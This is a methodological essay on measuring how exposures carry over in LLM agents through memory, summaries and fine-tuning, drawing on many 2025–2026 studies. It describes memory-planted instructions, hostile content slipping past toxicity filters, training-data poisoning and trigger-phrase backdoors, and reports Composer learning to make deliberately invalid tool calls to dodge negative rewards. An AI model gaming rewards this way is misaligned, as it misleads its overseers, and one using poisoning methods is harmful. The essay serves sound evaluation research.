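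The paper's measured variance ratios for questions that require tools are below five, at about 0.4 to 3.4, but the first saving would still be at least 61%. The paper also gives a simpler standard error that divides by nT, the total number of runs, as if all runs were independent. For the 10 tasks with 40 runs each, that formula would understate the uncertainty almost sixfold.

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) tested such a division of the budget on multiple-choice questions. In a pilot of 30 questions, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in the average score. New calls therefore went first to more questions and then, once the questions ran out, to different wordings of the prompt. Repeating every call three times instead gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error for the same budget.

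Wang (2025) seems to find the opposite in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. When he compared two models on the same questions, random variation in the answers usually added more noise than the choice of questions, so averaging repeated answers reduced the noise a lot. On a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest difference a paired comparison could typically establish was 8 points, and averaging reduced this to between 2 and 4.

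The two findings are consistent because subtracting one model's score from the other's removes much of the difference in difficulty between questions. Comparing forked pairs likewise removes much of the difference between snapshots. If carryover is similar from every snapshot, a repeat is nearly as informative as a new snapshot, though never more so. Averaging over repeats stops helping once most of the remaining variation is between questions or snapshots.

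Some repeats are still necessary to measure the noise floor. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* that an evaluator with one run per task cannot tell whether a second run would have ended differently. Limited to 1,100 outputs, they ran 880 coding tasks once and repeated a random 220 of them. For 15 of 16 model configurations, this gave narrower confidence intervals on average than drawing 1,100 runs at random from all the planned runs. A carryover evaluator could likewise repeat the neutral run on a random quarter of the snapshots.

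*Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) goes further and runs a pilot on every task, then gives more of the remaining runs to the tasks whose results vary more. A short pilot can miss this variation. If the assistant picks K 10% of the time, two runs agree 82% of the time, and when that happens the snapshot appears to have no random variation.

### Repeating the exposure session

As with the noise floor, repeating only the probe misses the variation in what the agent writes to memory. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan et al., 2026) measures this variation separately from evaluation noise in agents that improve themselves by writing prompts, skills or memories. It calls the variance between independently produced memories τ² and the variance between evaluations of the same memory σ².

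One of their methods, ReasoningBank, works through a set of training tasks once and saves up to three memories per task. With GPT-5.4 nano on simulated household chores, τ was 3.6 percentage points and σ was 3.0. From those figures, 16 evaluations could give very different precision:

| Memories built | Evaluations of each | Standard error of the average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 3.68 points |
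| 4 | 4 | 1.95 points |
| 16 | 1 | 1.17 points |

An evaluator who built one memory and calculated the standard error only from the spread of its 16 scores would get 0.75 points, about a fifth of the true figure. On spreadsheet tasks, the same method's memories hardly differed (τ was between 0 and 0.6 points), so evaluating one memory repeatedly would have done little harm. An evaluator can't know how much the memories differ without building several.

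Zeng and colleagues found that only 6 of 171 results in nine papers were averaged over more than one run of the whole process. The new methods led their closest competitors by a median of 3.4 points. Detecting a lead of that size would take about 5 independent runs per method on the spreadsheet tasks and 23 on a set of command-line tasks.

Building more memories can be expensive, however, and the advice to avoid repeats assumes that a repeat costs as much as a new case. Let c₁ be the cost of preparing a new forked pair up to the probe, and c₂ the cost of one more probe in both branches. Let v₁ be the variance in carryover between prepared pairs and v₂ the variance between probes of the same pair. The most efficient number of probes per pair is then

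r = √((c₁/c₂) × (v₂/v₁))

Suppose v₁ and v₂ are equal. If the probe directly follows the exposure, preparing a pair takes two sessions and probing it takes two more, so r is 1. If 40 sessions of office work come in between, preparing a pair takes 82 sessions and r is about 6. In that case, 8,400 sessions would allow 100 pairs with one probe each or 89 pairs with six each, and using six probes would reduce the variance by about a third. The six probes should be different requests on separate forks, unless the evaluator cares about only one request.

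Extra requests per snapshot help much less when requests from the same snapshot tend to give the same result. In the earlier data with four hotel requests per snapshot, most of the carryover came from six snapshots. If that pattern held, four requests per snapshot instead of one would reduce the snapshots needed from 96 to about 79, but raise the pairs needed from 96 to 316.

### Outcomes that never occur

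If an event has probability p, the chance of not seeing it in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives the 3/n limit in the payments example.

Ruling out a rate above one wrong payment in 10,000 runs therefore takes 30,000 runs with no wrong payments. A safe agent can still fail this test. If its true rate is half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a wrong payment. At a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%. The evaluator should either plan for a true rate well below the limit or do enough runs to allow for one or two wrong payments.

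The runs must also be independent. If the evaluator probes 100 memory stores 300 times each, and a planted instruction works either every time or never from a given store, the effective sample size is 100. The upper limit is then 3%, rather than the 0.01% that 30,000 independent runs would give.

Checking storage can take less work and still give an upper limit on the carryover rate. If 300 independent exposures leave no trace in memory, at most about 1% of such exposures could carry over through that memory, whatever the later request. This limit holds only if the search recognises paraphrases, and it does not cover carryover through sent emails or changed files.

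### When the agent rarely stores the exposure

A low storage rate lowers average carryover. If stored praise raises K's share by 15 points and unstored praise has no effect, average carryover is 12 points at a storage rate of 80% and 1.5 points at a rate of 10%. Storage rates in CarryoverBench ranged from 3.3% to 93.3%, depending on the model and the file, so a design with enough runs for one agent could have far too few for another.

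The next table assumes 18% discordant pairs throughout. The last column covers an evaluator who checks memory after the exposure session and analyses only the pairs in which the praise was there:

| Storage rate | Average carryover | Pairs needed if all count | Pairs needed if only stored cases count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12 points | 96 | 77 |
| 40% | 6 points | 391 | 153 |
| 20% | 3 points | 1,568 | 305 |
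| 10% | 1.5 points | 6,277 | 610 |
| 3.3% | 0.5 points | about 56,500 | 1,830 |

Analysing only the pairs in which the agent stored praise greatly reduces the number of runs needed, because the other pairs add only noise. But the agent stores praise after the evaluator has randomised the inputs, so the pairs with stored praise are not a random sample.

Suppose half the snapshots belong to business travellers and half to holidaymakers. For business travellers, the assistant stores the praise 60% of the time and, regardless of what it has read, picks K 24% of the time. For holidaymakers, the figures are 10% and 2%. The praise has no effect on the choice, but the assistant picks K in 21% of the cases where it stored the praise and in 13% of all neutral runs. Comparing those two rates would produce 8 percentage points of false carryover. Comparing each stored case with the neutral branch from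 its own snapshot removes the error in this example.

Even then, selection can bias the comparison. In some exposure sessions, the assistant may by chance write more notes, which both preserves the praise and pushes older preferences out of the index. Keeping only the exposed runs that stored the praise favors these sessions, while the neutral runs go through no similar selection. Requiring each neutral run to have stored its own document makes the selection more even, but may not fully balance it if the assistant is more likely to save praise than a neutral guide.

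Choosing runs by their outcome can also bias the estimated variance. For this reason, *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports run-to-run variation both for all completed runs and for only those that met a minimum threshold.

Another approach is to keep every pair and divide average carryover by the storage rate. In the hotel data, this gives 12/0.8 = 15 points per stored exposure, assuming unstored praise has no effect. The standard error grows in the same proportion, from 2.9 to 3.6 points, so dividing adds no statistical power.

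The evaluator can get most of the saving by probing all the stored pairs and a random sample of the others. If the others also show carryover, the praise is reaching later sessions by a route that the memory search missed. Estimating the storage rate precisely also takes enough exposures. Xu and colleagues found one stored instruction in 30 for GPT-5.4's task file, which gives an exact 95% interval of 0.1% to 17%. The experiment in the last column of the table would need a few hundred pairs if the true rate were 17%, and tens of thousands if it were 0.1%.

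## Tracing a detected effect to the part that carries it

Carryover of 12 points shows that the praise for chain K reaches later sessions, but not how. The assistant may have saved it in its notes, added it to a task file, or repeated it in an email that it later rereads. Deleting the notes will help only if the notes carry the effect.

### Clearing one store in both branches

To measure how much of the effect depends on one store, the evaluator crosses two choices: an exposed or a neutral history, and a store that is kept or cleared before the probe. All four arms come from the same snapshot. In this invented example, the assistant has a notes file and a mailbox, and the evaluator clears only the notes:

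| Notes before the probe | K picked after praise | K picked after neutral guide | Carryover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 22% | 10% | 12 points |
| Cleared | 19% | 15% | 4 points |

Subtracting the second difference from the first gives (22 − 10) − (19 − 15) = 8 points, which is the part of the carryover that depends on the notes. Something else carries the other 4 points, perhaps an email that the assistant sent after reading the praise.

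The neutral branch is needed here because clearing the notes also erases the preference for family-run hotels. An evaluator who looked only at the exposed branch would estimate the notes' contribution at 3 points instead of 8.

In statistics, a mediator is a variable that passes on a treatment's effect. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) recommends varying both the treatment and the mediator, in a factorial design, when researchers can manipulate the mediator directly, as an engineer can by editing a memory file. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) describes an alternative for surveys, in which each respondent does several versions of the task. It works only if there is no carryover from earlier tasks to later answers. Forks avoid this problem because none of the four runs comes before another.

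Estimating the difference between differences as precisely as the total carryover takes about twice as many snapshots and four times as many probe runs, because the extra arms mean it combines four noisy results instead of two.

The evaluator should also clear the store immediately before the probe. Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026) warn in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, a study of robots with memory, that a cleared memory fills up again from whatever the robot observes next. If the hotel assistant works through a few more sessions after the store is cleared, it may read its own email about K and write a new note.

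### Moving the memory to a fresh copy

The evaluator can also test the notes by transplanting them into fresh copies of the assistant that have never read the document. One copy receives the exposed assistant's notes, and another receives the neutral assistant's notes. If the first copy picks K more often than the second, the notes alone can carry an effect. Clearing the notes instead measures how much of the effect disappears without them.

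In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) simulated a social network of 50 agents, each with a fixed persona in its prompt and a memory that it wrote itself. They transplanted either the personas or the memories between saved copies of the agents. Across 20 pairs of donors and recipients, both kinds of swap moved the recipient's behaviour about 60% of the way towards the donor's, with memory having a slightly larger effect. They also restarted an agent inside a running simulation with another agent's accumulated state, and it behaved like the other agent from its next turn. This test transferred the conversation history along with the memory, so the result doesn't distinguish their effects.

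Transplanting memory may also change behaviour, so Zhang and colleagues replaced a robot's stored history sometimes with a donor's and sometimes with material from its own past. An evaluator can do the same by using the transplant software to reinstall an agent's own notes. Luo and colleagues' exact repeats did not include this step.

Donor and recipient should run on the same model, because the match between the model that wrote a memory and the model that reads it could affect the result. For this reason, *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, a 2026 study of memory portability, compares a model reading another model's store with the same model reading its own. A text memory also contains only what its writer put into words. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026), notes written by GPT-6 Astra more than doubled Gemini 3.8 Flash's success rate on robot tasks. But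 GPT-6 Astra always closed the gripper fully on a lifted object, so its notes never mentioned this, and the habit did not transfer.

### When two stores interact

The clearing and transplant tests agree only if each store makes a separate contribution. Suppose the praise is in both the notes and the mailbox. The table shows carryover in three invented cases:

| Where the praise is | Contributions add up | Either copy is enough | Both copies are needed |
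|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and mailbox | 12 points | 12 points | 12 points |
| Notes only | 8 points | 12 points | 0 points |
| Mailbox only | 4 points | 12 points | 0 points |
| Neither | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points |

Removing the praise from the notes takes the assistant from the top row to "Mailbox only". Transplanting the notes takes a fresh copy of the assistant from "Neither" to "Notes only". When the contributions add up, both tests show an effect of 8 points. When either copy of the praise is enough for the full effect, clearing only the notes or only the mailbox changes nothing, so an evaluator who cleared one store at a time would conclude that neither mattered. The transplant would show the full 12 points.

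If both copies are needed, the results are reversed. This could happen if the notes contain only the line "see the hotel guide in the inbox". Clearing either store then removes all 12 points, while transplanting the notes alone has no effect.

Alisch and colleagues' results suggest some overlap of this kind, because two separate contributions could not each account for 60% of the whole. One likely reason is that each agent wrote its memories while playing its persona, so the memories also describe the persona.

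With two stores, the evaluator can test all four combinations of cleared and intact stores. Ten stores have 1,024 combinations, so it is more practical to clear everything, confirm that carryover disappears, and then restore the most likely stores one at a time and in pairs.

### Replacing one stage at a time

Even when the notes carry the whole effect, the evaluator may want to know whether it depends on what the agent wrote, what it retrieved or how the model used the text. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, introduce AgingBench, a benchmark that separates these stages. It tests whether agents still remember facts after 50 to 200 sessions. Its creators put the same questions to the agent under three conditions:

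1. The agent uses its own retrieval on its own store.
2. Retrieval is perfect. Whatever the agent searches for, it gets every stored item that contains the right answer or a competing one.
3. The evidence is perfect. The agent gets the passages from the original conversations that state the right answer and the competing ones.

The gain in accuracy from condition 1 to condition 2 measures retrieval errors, where the stored items were good enough but did not reach the model. The gain from condition 2 to condition 3 measures writing errors, where the conversations contained the answer but the store had lost it or kept it in an unusable form. Any errors left in condition 3 come from how the model uses the information it is given. Testing a store of raw messages checks the method, because such a store loses nothing and so should show no writing errors.

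In one case, a user's budget app works with ZephyrBank, and a different app, used by someone called Alex, works with StarlingBank. When asked about the user's app after 50 sessions, six of seven memory systems answered StarlingBank. Three of them answered correctly with perfect retrieval, so their problem was in retrieval. The other three answered correctly only when given the original conversations, so their problem was in writing the memories. One of the systems with a retrieval problem had kept every message, and its search returned both banks but not the messages saying whose app used StarlingBank. Mem0, one of the systems with a writing problem, had stored a sentence saying "it" worked with StarlingBank, without saying what "it" was.

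Zhu and colleagues describe these results as diagnoses that point to a likely stage, "not as an exact causal decomposition". They assume that better evidence never lowers accuracy and report any clear violation as an anomaly. Some memory systems have no retrieval step because the whole memory goes into the prompt. For those, the researchers skip condition 2 and classify each error by whether the memory text contains the answer.

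Condition 3 gives a minimum rate for errors of use, because it removes the clutter that the model normally has to read through. After 50 sessions, agents given clean evidence failed on 2% to 3% of questions. When Zhu and colleagues mixed the same evidence into the text that each agent had received, the failure rate stayed at 2% for the store of raw messages but rose to 20% for Mem0.

Accuracy also depends on how the probe is worded. It was lower on requests that require a remembered fact without asking for it, such as drafting an email to "my gym", than on direct questions. For systems that search their memory, most of this drop came from failing to retrieve the fact. Systems with the whole memory in the prompt more often failed to use the fact even though it was there.

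AgingBench measures whether agents remember correctly and has no neutral branch. An evaluator can apply its three conditions to carryover by running each of them in both branches. For example, carryover might be 12 points with the assistant's own retrieval, 14 with perfect retrieval and 20 with the original document in view. Retrieval would then account for a loss of 2 points and writing to memory for a loss of 6.

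However, better evidence does not necessarily increase carryover. The model might recognise the original document as advertising and ignore it, yet follow a short note that says "K is the best choice in Berlin". Carryover would then be lower in condition 3, because summarising the document in a note had made its praise more persuasive.

### Summaries that pass a toxicity filter

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, studied a similar effect with hostile messages by simulating Reddit-style political threads in which agents reply in turn. The first agent to reply is told to be hostile in one version of each thread and constructive in the other. The later agents have the same neutral instructions in both versions. After each reply, a model updates a running summary of under 80 words for the agents that follow. They ran both versions of 200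 threads with GPT-4o mini and scored every message and summary with Detoxify, a classifier that rates toxicity from 0 to 1.

The summary works like an agent's memory, although all this happens within one thread and so is not carryover between sessions. Every summary scored below 0.5, the usual threshold for calling a text toxic. The average score was 0.085 after a hostile first reply and 0.0007 after a constructive one.

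To measure influence that such a filter would miss, Wang and colleagues define the sub-threshold propagation gap:

SPG(τ) = E[T | S < τ, hostile] − E[T | S < τ, neutral]

Here S is the toxicity of the summary, T is the toxicity of the next reply, and τ is the filter's threshold. The gap is the difference in average T between the hostile and neutral versions, counting only replies that follow summaries the filter would pass. At a threshold of 0.5, average T was 0.141 in the hostile version and 0.001 in the neutral one, a gap of 0.140.

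But the later agents in this test also saw the message they were replying to, which could be openly hostile. Further runs separated the two:

| What later agents saw | Average rise in toxicity | Sub-threshold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Previous message only | 0.166 | not applicable |
| Summary only | 0.012 | 0.097 |
| Both | 0.168 | 0.140 |

Adding the summary to the previous message raised average toxicity by only 0.002, so the gap of 0.140 is weak evidence about the summary's effect. The runs with the summary alone test that effect better, and their gap of 0.097 suggests that a summary can pass the filter and still make later replies more hostile.

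The size of this effect is uncertain. The average rise was only 0.012, which is hard to explain given that every summary passed. Wang and colleagues also report that the most toxic 5% of replies in these runs scored about 0.68 or higher. Those replies alone would bring the average to at least 0.034, so 0.012 seems too low. With Llama 3.1, a smaller model, the gap was 0.015 with a standard error of 0.008, even though agents saw the thread as well as the summary.

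Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should clean hostile messages before a model summarises them. Redacting toxic replies before summarisation reduced the gap to 0.0004, whereas rewriting finished summaries left it at 0.086. However, the rewriting rule applied only to summaries that scored above 0.5, and no summary scored that high in the runs without the rule. The comparison therefore shows that a filter with this threshold does not help, but leaves open whether a more thorough rewrite would.

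### Comparing only what passed the filter

A hostile first reply affects which summaries pass the filter, so the remaining summaries used to measure the sub-threshold gap may come from different kinds of thread in the two versions. This weakness would matter more with a stricter filter. Choosing only runs in which an agent stored the praise for K causes the same problem.

Suppose there are 50 threads on calm topics and 50 on heated ones. Later replies score 0.02 on calm topics and 0.20 on heated ones, however the first agent behaves, so the true effect is zero. After a constructive first reply, all 100 summaries pass. After a hostile one, the filter rejects 30 of the summaries on heated topics. The averages are then:

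- Hostile: (50 × 0.02 + 20 × 0.20)/70 = 0.07
- Neutral: (50 × 0.02 + 50 × 0.20)/100 = 0.11

The gap is −0.04, as if hostility made later replies friendlier. A real increase of 0.04 would be invisible.

This did not affect the main result, because every summary passed at a threshold of 0.5. The study also reports that at least 99% of summaries passed at every threshold tested, down to 0.03, but that conflicts with the hostile version's average score of 0.085. If no summary scored above 0.5, at least 12% of them must have scored above 0.03 to produce that average. The results for the strictest thresholds may therefore involve more selection than the study suggests.

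An evaluator can avoid the problem by keeping every run and counting how often the summary passes the filter and the next reply is toxic. This measures the harm that gets past the filter and preserves the random assignment. Using only pairs where both summaries pass would balance the topics in this example, but the result would apply only to threads where a hostile reply leaves a mild summary.

### Ordinary examples that steer later actions

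Memory can also affect behaviour without containing anything hostile or planted. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents that save completed tasks and retrieve similar ones as examples. One writes code to query health records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on networks of connected devices. The more closely a new task resembled the retrieved ones, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following.

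The correlation alone is weak evidence that the agents copied their memories, since similar tasks often have similar answers. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment that kept the driving agent's retrieved examples but replaced its own past paths with the correct ones. Performance improved immediately, so errors in the stored paths had been making later driving worse. When the agent stored every task it completed, the difference in performance between using its own paths and the correct ones grew over time, because each flawed path could become an example for later tasks and lead to more flawed paths.

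How the agents chose what to store made a large difference:

| What the agent stores | Health records, correct | Driving, successful | Network attacks, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the initial examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every completed task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks that match the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

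In the driving task, the agent did worse with examples that a language model had approved than with no new examples. A model can approve a path that is a poor guide for the next drive. Correctness is also an imperfect standard, because when the agent stored only paths close to the known answer, its own paths eventually became slightly better examples than the correct ones.

### Why searching memory is not enough

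A search for suspicious text would probably miss a slightly wrong driving path, a mild summary of an argument or a sentence about StarlingBank with an unclear "it". All three can mislead an agent, and the effect of the StarlingBank sentence depends on which entries the agent retrieves with it.

Alarming text in memory may have no effect. For example, the Letta agents that started with a history retrieved the planted instruction but never followed it. An inspector who counted suspicious entries would still have rated their memory as dangerous.

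Xiong and colleagues' deletion experiments show the advantage of judging memories by their effects. They deleted records that agents had used at least five times with poor average results. When they checked those results against known answers, accuracy at identifying network attacks rose from 63.3% to 67.7%. When they used a language model's ratings of the results instead, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1%. The starting accuracies differ because the language model had also chosen which tasks to store in the second version.

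A behavioural test has to measure the right behaviour. Zhang and colleagues gave a robot two different histories and then put it in an identical situation, where it had to return a block to its original tray. The robot's movements differed between the histories in all 64 pairs, but it reliably chose the correct tray under both histories in only 20. In another task, the history changed the robot's movements every time but never changed which tray it chose. Counting any change in movement as an effect of the remembered tray would have given a rate of 100% in both tasks.

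## Carryover through fine-tuning

Unlike a notes file, a model's weights contain no entries that an evaluator could read, clear or transplant. Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, slightly changes a very large number of weights, and no identifiable group of them holds the praise for chain K. If the developer keeps the changes in a separate adapter, removing it undoes all of them, including those unrelated to chain K.

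An update also affects everyone who uses the model, so the evaluator has to compare two models to detect this carryover. Comparing users who showed the assistant the praise with users who did not would not detect it, as with the colleagues who shared one memory.

### How use becomes training data

Ratings are the most familiar source of fine-tuning data. Users give a reply a thumbs up or down, and the developer trains the model to produce more replies like the ones they liked.

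A developer can also train a model on logged conversations without ratings, because a user's next message often shows what was wrong with the last reply. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) compares the model's original behaviour with what it would have done after seeing that message, and trains it towards the second. Such methods are meant to produce carryover, but it's hard to confine. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that one message can imply several changes that apply under different conditions, or give no reliable basis for a lasting change.

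Reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they earn a reward, can use people's reactions directly. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source example in which an editor's code suggestion counts as a success if the user presses Tab to accept it and a failure if the user ignores it for ten seconds.

The makers of the coding tool Cursor described a commercial system of this kind in March 2026, according to Daily Dose of DS, a machine learning course site. In each cycle, the system collects billions of tokens from users' work with the current version of the model, Composer, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights and tests the result. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a new version can go live as often as every five hours.

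Composer learned some unwanted behaviors. The training system originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by deliberately making invalid calls in tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor's engineers noticed through monitoring that Composer was editing less, so they changed the reward.

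Cursor also compared versions of Composer on live users. With the improved version, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often. These figures measure the combined effect of everything in the updates, so they don't isolate the effect of any single input.

Frequent updates also complicate tests of ordinary memory. If the exposure is in the morning and the probe is in the afternoon, the agent may be running on different weights by then. The evaluator should record the model version in every session and make sure both branches use the same one.

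### Two training runs from one checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, so it can play the part of the snapshot in a forked pair:

1. Save a checkpoint from before any training on the exposure.
2. Prepare two training sets that differ only in the exposure. One might contain 200 conversations in which users upvote replies recommending K, and the other 200 conversations with the same requests and upvotes for replies that compare several chains. Both also contain the same 1,800 ordinary conversations.
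3. Train one copy of the checkpoint on each set, with identical settings.
4. Clear any external memory in both arms and give both models the same probes.
5. Repeat the training in both arms with new random seeds.

The neutral training run is necessary because any fine-tuning can change a model a lot. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) checked whether planting a harmful behaviour in Llama 3.1 also damaged its general abilities. The original model answered 95% of a set of easy science questions correctly. Its score fell to 75% after fine-tuning with the poisoned examples and to 50% after fine-tuning without them. The poison therefore appears to lower the score by 20 points compared with the original model, but to raise it by 25 compared with the model fine-tuned without poison. Neither comparison isolates the poison's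 effect, because the poisoned training set may also have been more varied, and each score comes from one model and 100 questions.

An experiment by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), reported in *Conditional misalignment*, is a closer match. They trained one group of GPT-4.1 models on insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes, and a second group on secure code, with seven training runs per group. They then asked both groups unrelated questions, such as what the model thinks about gender roles, inside a similar teaching request. The first group gave harmful or hostile answers 7.1% of the time, and the second almost never did. However, the secure examples did not include the teaching request, so the difference reflects both the request and the flaws in the code.

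### Testing the order of training data

An AB/BA design works poorly for fine-tuning because changes to the weights persist after training stops. A model trained on A starts the B period as a different model, much like a patient cured by the first drug. Evaluators can avoid this by training separate copies of the same checkpoint on A and B.

Separate copies can also show whether the order of the training examples matters. Each arm trains on the same examples, with the exposure at the beginning, at the end or spread throughout. Each position needs its own neutral arm.

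Souly and colleagues ran the exposed half of this design. They used training examples to give Llama 3.1 a backdoor, meaning that it complied with harmful requests only when the prompt contained a particular trigger phrase. They trained five models for each combination of settings. Spreading the examples throughout training worked best. Putting them at the end worked about as well with 100 or more examples but failed with 20, although 20 could be enough at the beginning. Earlier clean training seems to have made the backdoor harder to learn, but the researchers have no good explanation for why.

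The position of an example in training can also determine how strongly the model learns from it. Many developers reduce the learning rate, the size of each update, as training goes on. When Souly and colleagues did so, poisoned examples at the end of training had little effect. An evaluator who wants to isolate the effect of order should keep the learning rate constant.

Even ordinary training examples can produce different results when their order changes. *LODESTAR* (2026), which presents a method for answering questions from retrieved documents, ran training three times with differently grouped and ordered questions from one pool. The average score had a standard deviation of 0.0054 across these runs, while repeating one run with the same order changed it by 0.0010. With three orders and one repeat, this is only a rough comparison, but it is a reason to draw a new order for each pair of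 training runs.

### The training run as the unit of replication

A training run produces one set of weights, so ten thousand probes can measure that model's behavior very precisely without showing how the next run would turn out.

Suppose the evaluator trains five models in each arm, and the share of K picks has a standard deviation of 4 points between runs of the same arm. The 95% margin for the difference between the arms is

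2.31 × 4 × √(2/5) = 5.8 points

The multiplier is 2.31 instead of 1.96 because ten runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The number of prompts does not appear in the formula. Once each model has answered enough prompts to measure its own share accurately, only more training runs can reduce the margin:

| Training runs per arm | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| 3 | 9.1 points |
| 5 | 5.8 points |
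| 10 | 3.8 points |
| 20 | 2.6 points |

With five models per arm, 2,000 prompts per model, and K's share near 10%, treating all the answers as independent would give a margin of error of about 0.8 points. A 3-point difference would then look like strong evidence, although chance differences between training runs could easily produce it.

A standard deviation of 4 points is realistic. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) describes fine-tuning models to reason in Greek. The researchers spent weeks interpreting differences between training sets, then trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, which sets the adapter's starting values and the order of the examples. Accuracy was 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a standard deviation of 4.4 points, and the 7.7-point range was larger than every effect they had been interpreting. They calculated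 that confirming the largest of those effects, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs per arm, which they did not have the resources for.

Three runs are too few to measure the standard deviation well. If results are roughly normally distributed, the true value could be anywhere from 2.3 to 28 points. The standard deviation also varies between set-ups. In *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026), adapters trained with three seeds had standard deviations of 0.9 to 1.6 points on four tasks. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech recognition, estimated that detecting the same numerical difference would take between 1 and 94 runs per configuration, depending on the measure. An evaluator should therefore estimate the variation with a pilot on the same model, data and probe.

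### Small doses in large training sets

Two experiments suggest that the number of harmful examples matters more than their share, so ordinary data from millions of users may not offset one person's input.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulates a user who can only write prompts and rate replies. The user gets the model to state a falsehood some of the time and upvotes it when it does. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 rated examples, 10% of them from this user. When the model had to choose between a true statement and the false claim that an imaginary animal exists, it chose the false one 51% or 65% of the time, depending on the user's prompts, up from 5% at baseline. For false financial news, 100 malicious examples among 10,000 ordinary ones still produced a rate of 73%, up from 34% at baseline.

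The choice of probe made a large difference. With open questions, such as what the animal is, training sets of up to 5,000 examples had no such effect. The falsehood appeared only in a preliminary test with 5,000 malicious examples out of 10,000, where it showed up in 16% of answers. By contrast, after the standard training with 2,000 examples, the model wrote the security flaw into its code in 60% of open coding tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it's easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to overturn what it knows.

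Souly and colleagues tested dilution on a much larger scale by training 72 models from scratch, with three runs for each configuration. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Each training set also contained 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase came before gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, even though the documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

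The researchers compared each model's output with and without the trigger, so each model served as its own control. For a preference such as choosing K, this comparison would miss any change that appears without the trigger, so the evaluator still needs a separately trained neutral arm.

### Traits that pass through numbers

Training data may carry an influence that a search of the data doesn't find. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported such an effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. For example, a "teacher" model instructed to love cats continues sequences of random numbers, and a filter removes any output that contains anything but numbers. A "student" copy of the same model, fine-tuned on the remaining outputs, then names cats as its favourite animal more often.

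Later work supports the finding but shows that it is fragile. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) reproduced the effect, but its strength varied by trait and task, and one model showed almost none. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a small adapter. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message. One set of students named owls in 21.4% of answers with the same system prompt in training and testing, but in 1.0% without it, about the same as the original model's 1.3%.

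Most of the variation in these experiments came from which numbers the teacher generated, and much less came from the random seed of the training run. Each replicate should therefore use newly generated exposure data, just as each replicate of a memory test repeats the exposure session.

The probe should not be too narrow either. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that training can strengthen related traits as well as the teacher's own. Nief and colleagues noticed that models trained to prefer wolves often named the wolverine, an answer that a search for the exact word "wolf" may misclassify.

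*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) followed a preference for owls through ten generations of models. Each generation was a fresh copy of the original model, fine-tuned on number sequences that the previous generation had written. In three such chains, the teachers named owls in every answer, the first generation did so in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth did so in 21.1%. The original model never named owls in 300 answers.

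Vo and colleagues based their confidence intervals on variation across the 20 test prompts. Treating each chain as one observation gives increases of 18, 20 and 25 points over the original model, with a 95% interval for the average of about 12 to 30 points. The effect remains clear, but they chose two of the three teachers because more of those teachers' output passed the filter, so the result may not apply to a teacher picked at random.

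### Restoring the checkpoint or training further

Restoring the earlier checkpoint completely removes the influence from the weights, but it also removes everything useful the model learned afterwards. The developer can then repeat the training without the exposure, which takes another full run. Outside testers of a hosted model can't restore a checkpoint or repeat the training.

Restoring a model's original weights does not remove an influence from the training data. Every generation in Vo and colleagues' chains started from the original weights, but the preference returned each time because an affected model had written the new training data. A developer who restores a checkpoint and then trains it on the affected model's conversations could bring back an influence in the same way.

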